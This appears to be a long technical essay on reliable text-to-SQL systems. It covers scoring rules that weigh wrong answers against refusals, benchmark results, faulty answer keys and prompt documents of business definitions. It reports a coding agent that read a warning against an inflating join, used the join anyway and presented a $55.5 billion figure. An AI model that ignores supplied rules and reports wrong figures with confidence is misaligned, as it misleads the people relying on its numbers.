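Suppose the shop's stock system requests a count of the lamps sold last month and automatically orders that many. If a join triples the count, the system orders three times as many lamps as it should. A person placing the order might remember that the last delivery is still in the storeroom, or find the figure odd without knowing why. The system has only the checks somebody wrote into it. A check that the reply is a whole number between 0 and 10,000 would accept both the right count and the tripled one.

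Explicit failures are much safer in this setting. An error message or "I can't answer that" is not a whole number, so the program stops or raises an alert. But if the code turns every failed reply into a zero, an explicit failure becomes a silent one.

A range check is still useful because it would catch a stock figure 1,000 times too large, like the ones the models produced for Contoso. It would miss the average order of $87.50 that should have been $75. Comparing the reply with last month's figure catches more errors, but it also stops the program in any month when sales really triple. A scheduled program may also use the same faulty query every night until somebody checks the stockroom, whereas a manager who asks for a total once makes at most one bad decision with it.

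### A price for each outcome

The experiments above show how errors get past people, but none of them measured the harm a wrong number does in a real business or medical decision. The system's owner has to judge that harm, and can then use a simple scoring rule to decide when the system should refuse.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. The penalty c is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. If a correct answer saves $20 of an analyst's time and a wrong one costs $200 on average, c is 10.

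Suppose the system has a query ready, and the probability that its result is right is p. The result is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Refusing earns 0. Answering is the better choice when p(1 + c) − c is greater than 0, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
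| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

With c = 2, it takes two right answers to offset one wrong answer, so the system has to be right more than two times in three. This bound rises quickly at first as c grows, then flattens. Raising c from 10 to 20 moves it only from 0.91 to 0.95, so an owner who is unsure whether a serious error cancels out ten right answers or twenty doesn't need an exact figure.

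The probability p is specific to each question. A system that is right 80 percent of the time overall might have a 99 percent chance of answering correctly when asked for the total of all orders and a 40 percent chance when asked for the return rate. At c = 10 it should answer the first question and refuse the second, although its overall accuracy is below the bound. For an unanswerable question p is 0, so refusing is better whenever the penalty is above 0. The rule assumes that the system has a usable estimate of p, which is hard to get.

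### How detection changes the penalty

The penalty is an average over the errors that people catch and the errors that they miss. Take two invented costs: a wrong answer that somebody catches costs 0.5, for the time spent checking and asking again, and one that nobody catches costs 20. If users catch 90 percent of wrong answers, then

c = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.45

and the system should answer when p is above 0.71. If users catch only 30 percent, c is 14.15 and the bound is 0.93. The model and its queries are the same in both cases. The only difference is who reads the answers and how carefully.

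The table below applies the same invented costs to the approximate detection rates from *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Those rates come from a different task, so they are only plausible values here.

| Readers | Wrong answers caught | Penalty c | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers (invented) | 90% | 2.45 | 0.71 |
| People with three passages | 81% | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| People with the full article | 74% | 5.6 | 0.85 |
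| People with a model's explanation | 41% | 12.0 | 0.92 |
| Hurried readers (invented) | 30% | 14.15 | 0.93 |
| A program with no checks (invented) | 0% | 20 | 0.95 |

Missed errors make up most of the penalty for a wrong answer, even when people miss few of them. If people catch 90 percent of errors, the 10 percent they miss still account for 2 of the 2.45 points. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a system less useful in a way that its designers may not expect. If the explanation lowers detection from 74 to 41 percent, the system has to refuse every question on which its chance of being right is between 0.85 and 0.92, to make up for the errors readers no longer catch.

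Giving a doubtful answer with a specific warning is sometimes a good compromise between answering and refusing. A reader who checks the number is more likely to catch an error, which lowers c. *To Believe or Not To Believe* cites earlier experiments in which first-person hedges from a chatbot lowered people's trust and raised their accuracy.

The calculation does not account for how easy an error is to catch. A stock total 1,000 times too large could do enormous damage, but a stock manager will probably reject it on sight. An average that is off by 1 percent will pass unnoticed but rarely change a decision. The most harmful errors tend to be between these extremes, large enough to change what somebody does but small enough to believe. The shop's $350 is one of them if the manager has no clear memory of the month. A single c for a whole system is therefore crude, and it makes more sense to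 set a high penalty for questions about payroll or drug doses and a low one for questions about website visits.

### What a refusal costs

So far refusals have carried no penalty, which is too lenient. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions and refuses them all. Its users avoid 20 wrong answers but lose 80 right ones. At c = 10, refusing is the better choice, because answering would have scored 80 − 200 = −120. At c = 2, answering would have scored 80 − 40 = 40, so refusing loses 40 points.

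A refusal can also do harm beyond the missing answer, if it delays a decision or wastes the user's time. If each refusal costs r, then refusing earns −r instead of 0, and answering is better when p(1 + c) − c is greater than −r. The bound falls to

p > (c − r) / (1 + c)

With c = 2 and r = 0.5, the bound drops from 0.67 to 0.50. If r is as large as c, the bound is 0 and the system should always answer, because a missing number is then as bad as a wrong one. The penalty r applies only to questions the data could answer.

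How much harm a refusal does depends largely on what the user does next. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier system, NaLIR, with which people who knew little SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks, compared with 56 using a search page built from filters. A refusal could send such users back to the filters. Users who know SQL can write the query themselves, but the participants who did so got 36 percent of their answers wrong. They got half of the hard questions wrong, and those are the questions a cautious system would be most likely to refuse. They also took about three and a half minutes longer per question than the tool's users.

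The scoring rule can include this. Suppose that after every refusal the user finds an answer elsewhere, which is right with probability s, and that its errors cost the same c. The search takes effort worth e points. Refusing then earns s(1 + c) − c − e, and the comparison with answering simplifies to

p > s − e / (1 + c)

The penalty now affects the threshold only through the effort term. If the user would otherwise write the query by hand and be right 64 percent of the time, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.64, even with c = 10, where the threshold under the plain rule was 0.91. If the refusal goes to an expert who is right 93 percent of the time, roughly the score that database engineers and students achieved on BIRD, the threshold is 0.93 minus an allowance for the expert's time. At c = 10, it falls to 0.84 if the expert's effort is worth one right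 answer. So a system that can pass hard questions to an analyst should refuse more often than one whose users must write the query themselves.

This version favors guessing more than most real cases warrant, because some users who get a refusal wait or knowingly decide without a number. It also assumes that people notice the model's errors and their own equally often. The study gives no reason to think that people judge their own queries better, since positive remarks did not indicate correctness among those writing by hand either.

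Refusing too often also does harm that takes longer to appear. Users may stop asking, or they may reword the question until they get a number. If each attempt at a question that should be refused has an independent 10 percent chance of returning a number, five attempts have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one silent failure. A refusal that names the missing data ("the tables don't record costs") gives the user a reason to stop trying, unlike a request to rephrase.

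The case for answering freely is strongest in exploratory work. An analyst looking for regions where sales might be falling will check any promising lead before acting on it, so a wrong number wastes a few minutes, while a missed lead may do more harm. With c = 0.2, the bound is 0.17, and almost any reasonable query is worth running. But the analyst may paste a chart into a slide, and a colleague may quote it to the board, at which point a wrong figure carries the penalty of a published result. A system can reduce this risk by marking exploratory results as unchecked in the exported file as well as on the screen.

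### Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

Execution accuracy gives 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else, so c is 0. The bound is then also 0, and a system scores highest by answering every question, even when it is almost certainly wrong. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while a refusal scores 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare a model to a student who guesses when unsure in a hard exam, because a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one. They argue that some false statements arise from the statistics of a model's early training, but persist because developers optimise models for tests that penalise admitting uncertainty. They want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few more tests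 for false statements won't fix this while accuracy still decides the main leaderboards.

Mishra and colleagues' results on Oracle databases, where schema hints gave GPT-4o 68 more correct results and 107 more wrong ones, show how much the scoring can matter for text-to-SQL. If a query that crashed counts as a refusal, the totals for different penalties are:

| Model and prompt | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
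|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without schema | 239 | 164 | 89 | 14 |
| GPT-4o with schema hints | 307 | 125 | −57 | −239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with schema hints | 357 | 238 | 119 | 0 |

The hints clearly improve GPT-4o's accuracy, but they lower its score once a wrong answer cancels more than about 0.64 of a right one. At c = 3, the least accurate of the three systems has the highest score, because the database rejected most of its bad guesses. When c is above about 3.2, all three score below zero, and a system that refused every question would beat them. Hiding the schema would still be a poor remedy, because the hints produce many more correct queries. The task is to keep those and withhold the wrong ones. But a developer who tunes prompts by execution accuracy alone has no reason to add such a filter, and would lose points whenever it withheld a correct answer.

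*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and to benchmarks graded by another language model. If the grader gives higher scores to long, confident replies, training pushes the model to make up detailed answers. The paper's example of a benchmark with partial credit is WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even with partial credit, "I don't know" appears to score lower under WildBench's grading instructions than a fair reply with minor false statements.

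*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring argument alongside two other explanations for false answers. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. The other is that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model. If either is right, better scoring won't remove all false answers. But the proof covers every conceivable input, so it sets no useful minimum on how often a system must be wrong about a shop's orders, and developers can change how they reward the raters' preference. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to use those signals.

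In text-to-SQL, Lee and colleagues had already built a penalty for wrong answers into TrustSQL in 2024. Penalties also have a weakness, because the benchmark's designer has to choose the size of the penalty, c, and a hospital and a shop would choose different values. If evaluators publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, each reader can apply their own penalty.

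## Testing a system so that wrong answers and refusals are counted separately

To publish those three counts, an evaluator needs to include some questions that the system should refuse to answer, and to record wrong answers separately from cases where the system gave no answer. Execution accuracy on a standard benchmark provides neither, so a company that wants to know how often its own system fails silently has to build a test.

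### Building the test

1. Collect questions in the proportions in which users ask them. Old requests to the company's analysts are a good source, because people wrote them without knowing what the tables contain. A developer who knows the schema will mostly think of questions that it can answer.
2. Decide what the system should do with each question before running it. A clear question needs a gold query. An ambiguous one needs a list of its reasonable readings, and an unanswerable one needs a note of which data are missing.
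3. Run the system and record the final reply that a user would see, as a right number, a wrong number, a refusal or a clarifying question. An error message counts as a refusal here.
4. Compute three shares. Coverage is the share of questions that the system chooses to answer. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The false success rate is the share of those answers that are wrong or that the system should not have given.

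Suppose the shop tests its system on 100 questions and gets these invented results:

| Question type | Right number | Wrong or unwarranted number | Refused | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (70) | 56 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Ambiguous (10) | – | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Unanswerable (20) | – | 4 | 15 | 1 |

The system gave 72 answers, so its coverage is 72 percent. Of those answers, 56 were correct, so the selective accuracy is 78 percent and the false success rate is 22 percent. On the clear questions, 56 of 62 answers were correct, or 90 percent. An evaluator who tested only clear questions would have missed 10 of the 16 false answers.

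A perfect system would have answered only the 70 clear questions, so higher coverage is not always better. Publishing the whole table lets readers whose users ask more unanswerable questions reweight the rows.

When a response goes in the "asked" column, someone has to answer the model's clarifying question so that the evaluator can see whether it leads to a right answer. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark of 600 tasks with ambiguous parts, uses a simulated user for this. The conversation follows a fixed protocol in one of the benchmark's two settings, and in the other the model decides when to ask the user and when to explore the database.

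### Two systems with the same accuracy

Take two systems that each answer 70 of 100 clear questions correctly. System A gets the other 30 wrong. System B gets 5 wrong and refuses 25. Under the scoring rule above, they compare like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75% |
| Selective accuracy | 70% | 93% |
| False success rate | 30% | 7% |
| Score at c = 0 | 70 | 70 |
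| Score at c = 1 | 40 | 65 |
| Score at c = 10 | −230 | 20 |

Execution accuracy is the score at c = 0, when wrong answers carry no penalty, and the two systems tie on it. System A does more harm than good if each wrong answer cancels more than 2.3 right ones, while the threshold for System B is 14.

A real system that refuses questions it would get wrong will usually also refuse some it would get right. If System B also refused 10 questions it would have answered correctly, it would have 60 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 35 refusals. It would then rank below System A on any accuracy leaderboard, but it would still be the better system for anyone whose c is above 0.4.

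### TrustSQL in 2024

TrustSQL, by Lee and colleagues, applied this kind of scoring to models that are now old. Its answerable questions come from four existing datasets: ATIS (flights), Advising (university courses), EHRSQL (hospital records) and Spider (many small databases). The researchers had GPT-4 reword the questions in ATIS and Advising and checked the results by hand. They also arranged the data so that some test questions needed query structures that never appeared in the training set.

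They then wrote an equal number of unanswerable questions, of the kinds described earlier. Many of these ask about a column that the database lacks as if it existed. They based the questions that go beyond SQL on a list of 27 tasks, such as anomaly detection and web search, and used GPT-4 to write the ones that call for outside expertise. All the unanswerable questions went into the test set, so no system could be trained on them. They left out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation.

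TrustSQL's reliability score follows the same rule, counts any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, and gives 1 point for each correct refusal. The score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. A system that refuses every question scores 50 whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so any system that scores below 50 is worse than one that answers nothing.

Lee and colleagues used penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of test questions, so that at c = N a single wrong answer outweighs everything else. Because a higher penalty lowers the score only through wrong answers, the published scores reveal how many there were. On ATIS, one system fell from 88.9 at c = 0 to −2.5 at c = 10. The drop of 91.4 points, divided by 10, means that 9.14 percent of the 952 questions got a false answer, or 87 questions. The same arithmetic gives the other counts here:

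| System on ATIS | Right answers | False answers | Needless refusals | Correct refusals | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question check | 376 | 87 | 19 | 470 | 88.9 | −2.5 | −8,600 |
| Five-way vote | 164 | 24 | 298 | 466 | 66.2 | 41.0 | −2,300 |
| Question and SQL checks | 43 | 3 | 430 | 476 | 54.5 | 51.4 | −245.5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 476 | 476 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

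GPT-3.5 wrote the SQL in all but the last row. In the "question check" system, GPT-4o first screened out questions that looked unanswerable. The system with both checks also had GPT-4o review the finished query. In the five-way vote, GPT-3.5 wrote five queries and the system answered only if all five agreed.

The system with both checks has the best score at c = 10, but it gets that score by declining 430 of the 476 questions it could have answered. Few users would keep such a system, but it scores well because half the test questions are unanswerable and it gets credit for refusing them. The counts also show that, of the four systems, the question check scores best until c reaches about 3.4, the vote from there to about 5.3, and the two checks together from there to about 14. Above that, refusing every question scores best.

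On the other three datasets, only one system scored above 50 at c = 10. It scored 50.1 on Spider by answering a single question correctly and refusing the rest. DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, two multi-step methods with leading results on ordinary benchmarks, scored between 61 and 76 at c = 0 with the question check in front of them, but between −40 and −311 at c = 10. T5, a smaller model that the researchers trained on each dataset and allowed to answer only when it gave its own output a high probability, scored much higher at c = 10, from −18 to 37.

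Some false answers got past both of GPT-4o's checks. For example, one question asked for the average attendance capacity of all the shows. The database records attendance but not capacity, and the system returned the average attendance, 1326.4.

### Hospital records: the EHRSQL 2024 shared task

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task, a research competition in which teams work on the same data. It used the same reliability score with a more plausible mix of questions. The answerable questions started from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital, and the database held the records of 100 patients. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable, so a system that refused every question scored 20.

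More than 100 people applied and eight teams finished. In the table below, "correct decisions" are right answers plus correct refusals. The counts are again calculated from the published scores.

| Team | Correct decisions | False answers | Needless refusals | c = 0 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 1,029 | 8 | 130 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| PromptMind | 964 | 9 | 194 | 82.6 | 74.9 |
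| ProbGate | 956 | 9 | 202 | 81.9 | 74.2 |
| KU-DMIS | 841 | 15 | 311 | 72.1 | 59.2 |
| AIRI NLP | 804 | 29 | 334 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 780 | 27 | 360 | 66.8 | 43.7 |
| Saama Technologies | 621 | 20 | 526 | 53.2 | 36.1 |
| Project PRIMUS | 165 | 849 | 153 | 14.1 | −713.4 |

The winning system gave about 800 answers, of which 8 were false, a false success rate of about 1 percent. It scores higher than a system that refuses every question as long as one wrong answer cancels fewer than about 100 right ones. No team had a positive score at c = N, where one wrong answer cancels as many right ones as there are questions (1,167), but this only shows that every team gave at least one wrong answer.

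These results are far better than TrustSQL's, mainly because the conditions were easier. The teams had 5,124 training questions about the same database, and 100 of the 134 question templates in the test also appeared in training. The winning team trained its model further on unanswerable questions it had labelled automatically, and the organisers warn that adapting to a fixed test set this way may not carry over to live use. ProbGate set its threshold for refusing from the share of unanswerable questions in the practice data, which matched the share in the test. A company with a new system does not know that share and does not have thousands of worked examples.

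The models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would get. However, the ranking depends on c regardless of the models' age.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these counts rely on comparing the model's result with the gold query's result on one database. That comparison can be wrong if an incorrect query returns the right result by chance or if the gold query is faulty, and an ambiguous question has no single right result to match.

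A wrong query can return the right result by chance. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes ReViSQL, a method that trains a model by rewarding queries whose results match the gold result. The researchers ran the rewarded queries through VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries would return different results, and it found one for 32.8 percent of them. For example, one question asked how much a customer spends on book orders on average. The model averaged the prices of individual items instead of the order totals, and got the right number because every order by that customer contained one item.

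The 32.8 percent figure comes from a training run, and some of the databases VeriEQL finds may contain combinations of data that no real company would store. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with a tool that generates test databases containing duplicates, missing values and other awkward cases, and lets the evaluator set the rules the data must satisfy.

Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, measured how much benchmark scores depend on luck. A language model reads the question and the schema, without the gold query, and fills a small second database with rows meant to expose mistakes. A query then counts as correct only if it matches the gold query on both databases. The scores below use whichever version of the second database lowered each system's score the most:

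| Benchmark | System | One database | Both databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| BIRD | CSC-SQL | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Spider | C3 | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| Spider 2.0 (SQLite part) | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4's score falls from 54 to 35 of the 135 questions. Not every lost point is an exposed error, because adding a second condition can only lower a score and the gold query is still treated as correct. If the gold query is wrong and a correct query happened to match it on the original data, the two may give different results on the second database, and the correct query is then marked wrong. The generated data also have faults. In a sample of 500 BIRD questions, the gold query returned nothing on the second database in 84 cases, for example because the generated rows contained "owner" where the gold query looked for "OWNER".

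**Wrong gold queries.** Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked how often the answer key is wrong. They had OpenAI's o3 model test each question and gold query by running up to 30 queries of its own, then reviewed by hand everything it flagged. They also looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database, and added errors that the data company Arcwise had found earlier. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public gold queries. Spider 2.0 is a harder successor to Spider, and the Snow version runs on Snowflake.

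| Fault (a question can have several) | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query does not fit the question | 77 | 37 |
| Gold query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |

Many of the faults in the gold queries are silent failures that models also produce. One query swaps longitude and latitude. Others omit nearly all of a period's last day, because an end date without a time is treated as midnight at the start of that day. Four of the Spider 2.0 queries create duplicate rows when they combine data and never remove them. In the BIRD questions about Formula 1, the annotators left out drivers who finished a lap or more behind the winner.

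A fault does not always change a score, since Jin and colleagues also count problems such as an unclear output format. But the audit may have missed some faults. When the ReViSQL team used a similar o3 reviewer on about 2,500 BIRD training questions, it caught only 24.5 percent of the errors that human experts found. In that set, 52.1 percent of the gold queries were wrong. In a separate audit, Alrashed and colleagues at Google traced over two thirds of apparent model failures to flawed labels.

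To see how benchmark errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors and rescored 16 systems. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, so about 8 answers in 100 had been marked right because they matched a faulty key. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. With only 100 questions, chance could account for some of the smaller moves. But the ranking on the original 100 questions agreed closely with the ranking on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and only weakly with the ranking on the corrected 100 (0.32).

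A faulty answer key can also teach models to fail silently. Several gold queries count rows without removing duplicates. ReViSQL trained a model on the uncorrected data, and the model removed duplicates in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

**Ambiguous questions.** A request for "a list of customers" could rightly return names, ID numbers or both, as Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out, but most evaluation software accepts only one gold query. This matters more as models improve. The ReViSQL team examined 64 cases in which its best model disagreed with the gold query on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. It attributed 44 to ambiguity and 20 to real defects in the model's SQL:

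| Source of disagreement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which table, column or value | 9 | "Fresno schools" could mean the city or the county |
| Form of the output | 20 | A lap time in milliseconds or in minutes and seconds |
| Which rows to include | 15 | "Single-bonded molecules" could have one single bond or only single bonds |
| Defect: data misread or filter missing | 12 | Rows for school districts stay in a list of schools |
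| Defect: supplied definition ignored | 3 | The query returns the wrong one of several "type" columns |
| Defect: join, output or totals | 5 | A join drops valid rows |

Two of the researchers sorted the cases, so they were judging their own model, and another team might have classified some differently. More seriously, a defensible reading of a question is still a silent failure for a user who meant the other one. The ambiguity cases in the first and third rows therefore belong with the defects unless the system stated its interpretation. The second row is more mixed. Milliseconds are easy to recognise, but another case has a ratio where the gold query returns a percentage, and a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

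A company testing its system on a few hundred of its own questions can address this mostly by hand. Two people should write or check each gold query, and someone should read every disagreement before counting it as an error. Reading a sample of the matches, or running them on a second database, will also catch some wrong queries that happened to return the right result.

### Where the best systems stand in late 2026

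In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD leaderboard with 80.04 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. By late August the top score was 82 percent. The AI company Thinking Machines reported in a 2026 article on training a model to write SQL that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s, at a higher cost. BIRD also has a track for single trained models. According to Google Cloud, this track excludes systems that combine several models or re-rank their outputs, so scores from different tracks are not directly comparable.

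ReViSQL-K2.6, a version of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, has the highest score, 92.97 percent on BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected gold queries. It wrote 16 queries for each question and chose one that gave the most common result. With a single query it scored 91.37 percent. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96 percent on BIRD's original hidden test, which has different questions and a different answer key.

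Scores on Spider 2.0 vary widely with the version. A larger-budget ReViSQL run, with 128 queries per question on Qwen3-235B, scored 55.58 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow, and GPT-5.4 scored 40 percent on the SQLite part in Habibollah and Rafiei's test. Both results come from research papers and are not the top scores on the Spider 2.0 leaderboard. A high leaderboard score would also need careful reading, because in the version that Jin and colleagues audited, a system had to strip quotation marks from its output to pass seven of the questions, though the questions did not mention this. The Spider 2.0 team updated its gold queries in October 2025, after the date of the audited copy.

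None of these figures separates wrong answers from refusals. A system that scores 82 percent on BIRD might answer the other 18 percent wrongly or refuse them all. At c = 2, it would score 46 in the first case and 82 in the second. The benchmarks also leave out questions that the data cannot answer, and BIRD supplies a written hint with each question that needs one, such as which code marks the owner of an account. In the 2024 standings on BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* page, an IBM system scored 67.86 percent with the hints and 57.13 percent without them.

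### How many questions it takes

Suppose a system gives 100 answers in a test and all are right. The true rate of silent failure could still be 2 percent, since a system with that rate would get through 100 answers without an error about 13 percent of the time. In general, if the true rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

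(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An evaluator who sees no errors in n answers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| To show that the rate is below | Answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Refusals do not count towards the 300 answers, so a system with 75 percent coverage needs about 400 questions to produce them. If one answer is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers, so showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 475 answers.

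The size of the test should depend on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering is better than refusing on average if the false success rate is below 1/(1 + c), and showing this takes about 3(1 + c) answers with none wrong. That is about six answers for website statistics at c = 1, 33 at c = 10, and 3,000 for drug doses at c = 1,000. A system can pass on average and still get one group of questions nearly always wrong, so each important kind of question needs its own sample.

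When there are several errors, a confidence interval is more useful. The ReViSQL researchers use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate p in n answers, its 95 percent limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

System B gave 5 wrong answers out of 75, so its observed false success rate is 7 percent, with a confidence interval from 3 to 15 percent. The EHRSQL winner gave 8 false answers out of about 800, and its interval is 0.5 to 1.9 percent. Even with the 498 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, the interval around a score of 93.8 percent is about four points wide, which is wider than many of the gaps between adjacent systems on a leaderboard.

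This arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent and that the evaluator marks them correctly. The 934 answerable questions in the EHRSQL test came from 134 templates, and a model that misreads a template is likely to fail on most of its questions, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. Similarly, testing a system on three hundred rewordings of ten questions gives little evidence about how it will handle an eleventh. An evaluator who wrongly marks one answer in a hundred as correct also cannot show that a system fails silently less than once in a thousand.

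## Writing business definitions into the prompt

The simplest way to supply business definitions that a schema leaves out is to write them in the model's prompt, next to the table definitions. The model can still write a query that ignores them, whereas a compiler or rule checker would reject that query.

### What the document contains

The document in the Contoso test covers which table to use for each kind of question, how to calculate each measure, which columns to join, how the data are encoded, and how to interpret vague words such as "sales". Anthropic (2026), whose staff get most of their business figures by asking Claude, also documents what one row of each table represents, which filter every query on a given subject needs, and when not to use a table.

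For the shop, with the `status` column added, a short version might look like this:

```
TABLES
orders: one row per order. Use it for revenue and order counts.
order_lines: one row per product on an order. Use it for questions
about products.

MEASURES
Revenue = SUM(orders.total) where status <> 'cancelled'. In dollars.
Average order value = revenue / number of orders not cancelled.

JOINS
order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id. An order can have several lines,
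so never add up orders.total after this join. Select the orders first.

DATA
Product names start with a capital letter: 'Lamp', not 'lamp'.

DEFAULT READINGS
"Sales" means revenue. "Average order" means average order value.

NOT IN THE DATA
Costs. Do not estimate profit. Reply that the tables don't record costs.
```

A plain join put the revenue from orders that include a shelf or a mirror at $200. A model given only the schema has to guess how to combine the tables and whether cancelled orders count. The document contains both rules, so a model that also has the document can apply them and return $100.

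A model cannot guess some of these facts. *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a drug-safety database, where a user asked how many follow-up letters had gone out to patients. The database has no column for letters, because staff file them as case attachments whose classification contains "FU Attempt". The model found them only when it was given a document that explained this.

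The entry under "default readings" settles an ambiguous question in advance, which makes the answers consistent but not right for everyone. A manager who wants the average number of products per order now gets a dollar amount every time, so the reply should still state which reading it used. The last entry is meant to make the model correctly refuse to give a profit figure instead of inventing one.

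A model can also read a rule and break it. Omni, an analytics software company, gave a coding agent Omni's semantic layer as reference text and asked for the five marketing campaigns with the most potential sales. The agent found the right definitions, including a comment that joining through the membership table inflates the totals. It used that join anyway and reported a campaign worth $55.5 billion. An error that large is easy to notice, but the same join would only double the value of a campaign with two members, which is easier to miss.

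### The Contoso benchmark

Rumiantsau and Fokeev spread their 100 Contoso questions evenly over five levels of difficulty. Each model received the question and the definitions of all 25 tables, and wrote one query. The researchers then repeated the test, adding only a document that an analyst had written by hand. They describe it as 4 KB, but it is 8,969 characters long, or about 2,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

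Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results. It received the question, the schema, the reference query, the model's query, and the results of both queries, but not the document. It accepted small numerical differences and harmless formatting differences, such as a percentage in place of a decimal. One reference query ran out of memory, which left 99 questions.

| Model | Right with schema only | Right with document | Questions the document fixed | Questions it broke |
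|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The improvement in each of the three models is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0015). The models did not differ significantly from each other with or without the document, and with it the best and worst were one question apart. One model may still be better than another, because a test with 99 questions can easily miss a gap of five points. But for these questions, writing the document helped far more than switching models would have. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* estimates that writing one takes an analyst an afternoon.

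With the document, each model also got between four and eight questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Some of these errors may be chance, since a model can write a different query each time it sees the same question. In other cases a rule may have misled the model, so anyone who adds a rule should rerun the questions that already worked.

Cube sells semantic layers, so it has an interest in the result. The study covers one dataset and tests only single queries, not agents that can explore the data. The judge was one of the tested models, although Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the page that accompanies the published code, describes it as different from all of them. A judge that favours its own model family would probably do so with or without the document, so any such bias threatens the comparison between models more than the measured improvement. The questions' heavy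 reliance on conventions is a bigger concern. The document's author had not seen the final questions, but knew the dataset and wrote down the conventions they test. A company whose users mostly ask plain questions should expect a smaller gain.

### How many of the remaining failures are silent

With the document, each model still failed on 31 or 32 of the 99 questions. Many of these called for percentiles, correlations or rankings that the document didn't define, or for long queries with several stages. Rumiantsau and Fokeev conclude that the document shifts failures away from silent ones, but the published results can't support this, because neither the paper nor the repository gives a count of how many failed queries ran and how many crashed. Cube has released the query, the returned rows and any error for every question, so someone could do the count.

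In the worst case, where all the remaining failures are silent, the system does more harm than good if each wrong answer undoes the benefit of more than about 2.1 right ones. With the schema alone, the threshold is about 0.8 to 1.0. The document therefore makes the system usable for low-stakes questions, but letting it answer every question about payroll would still be a bad idea.

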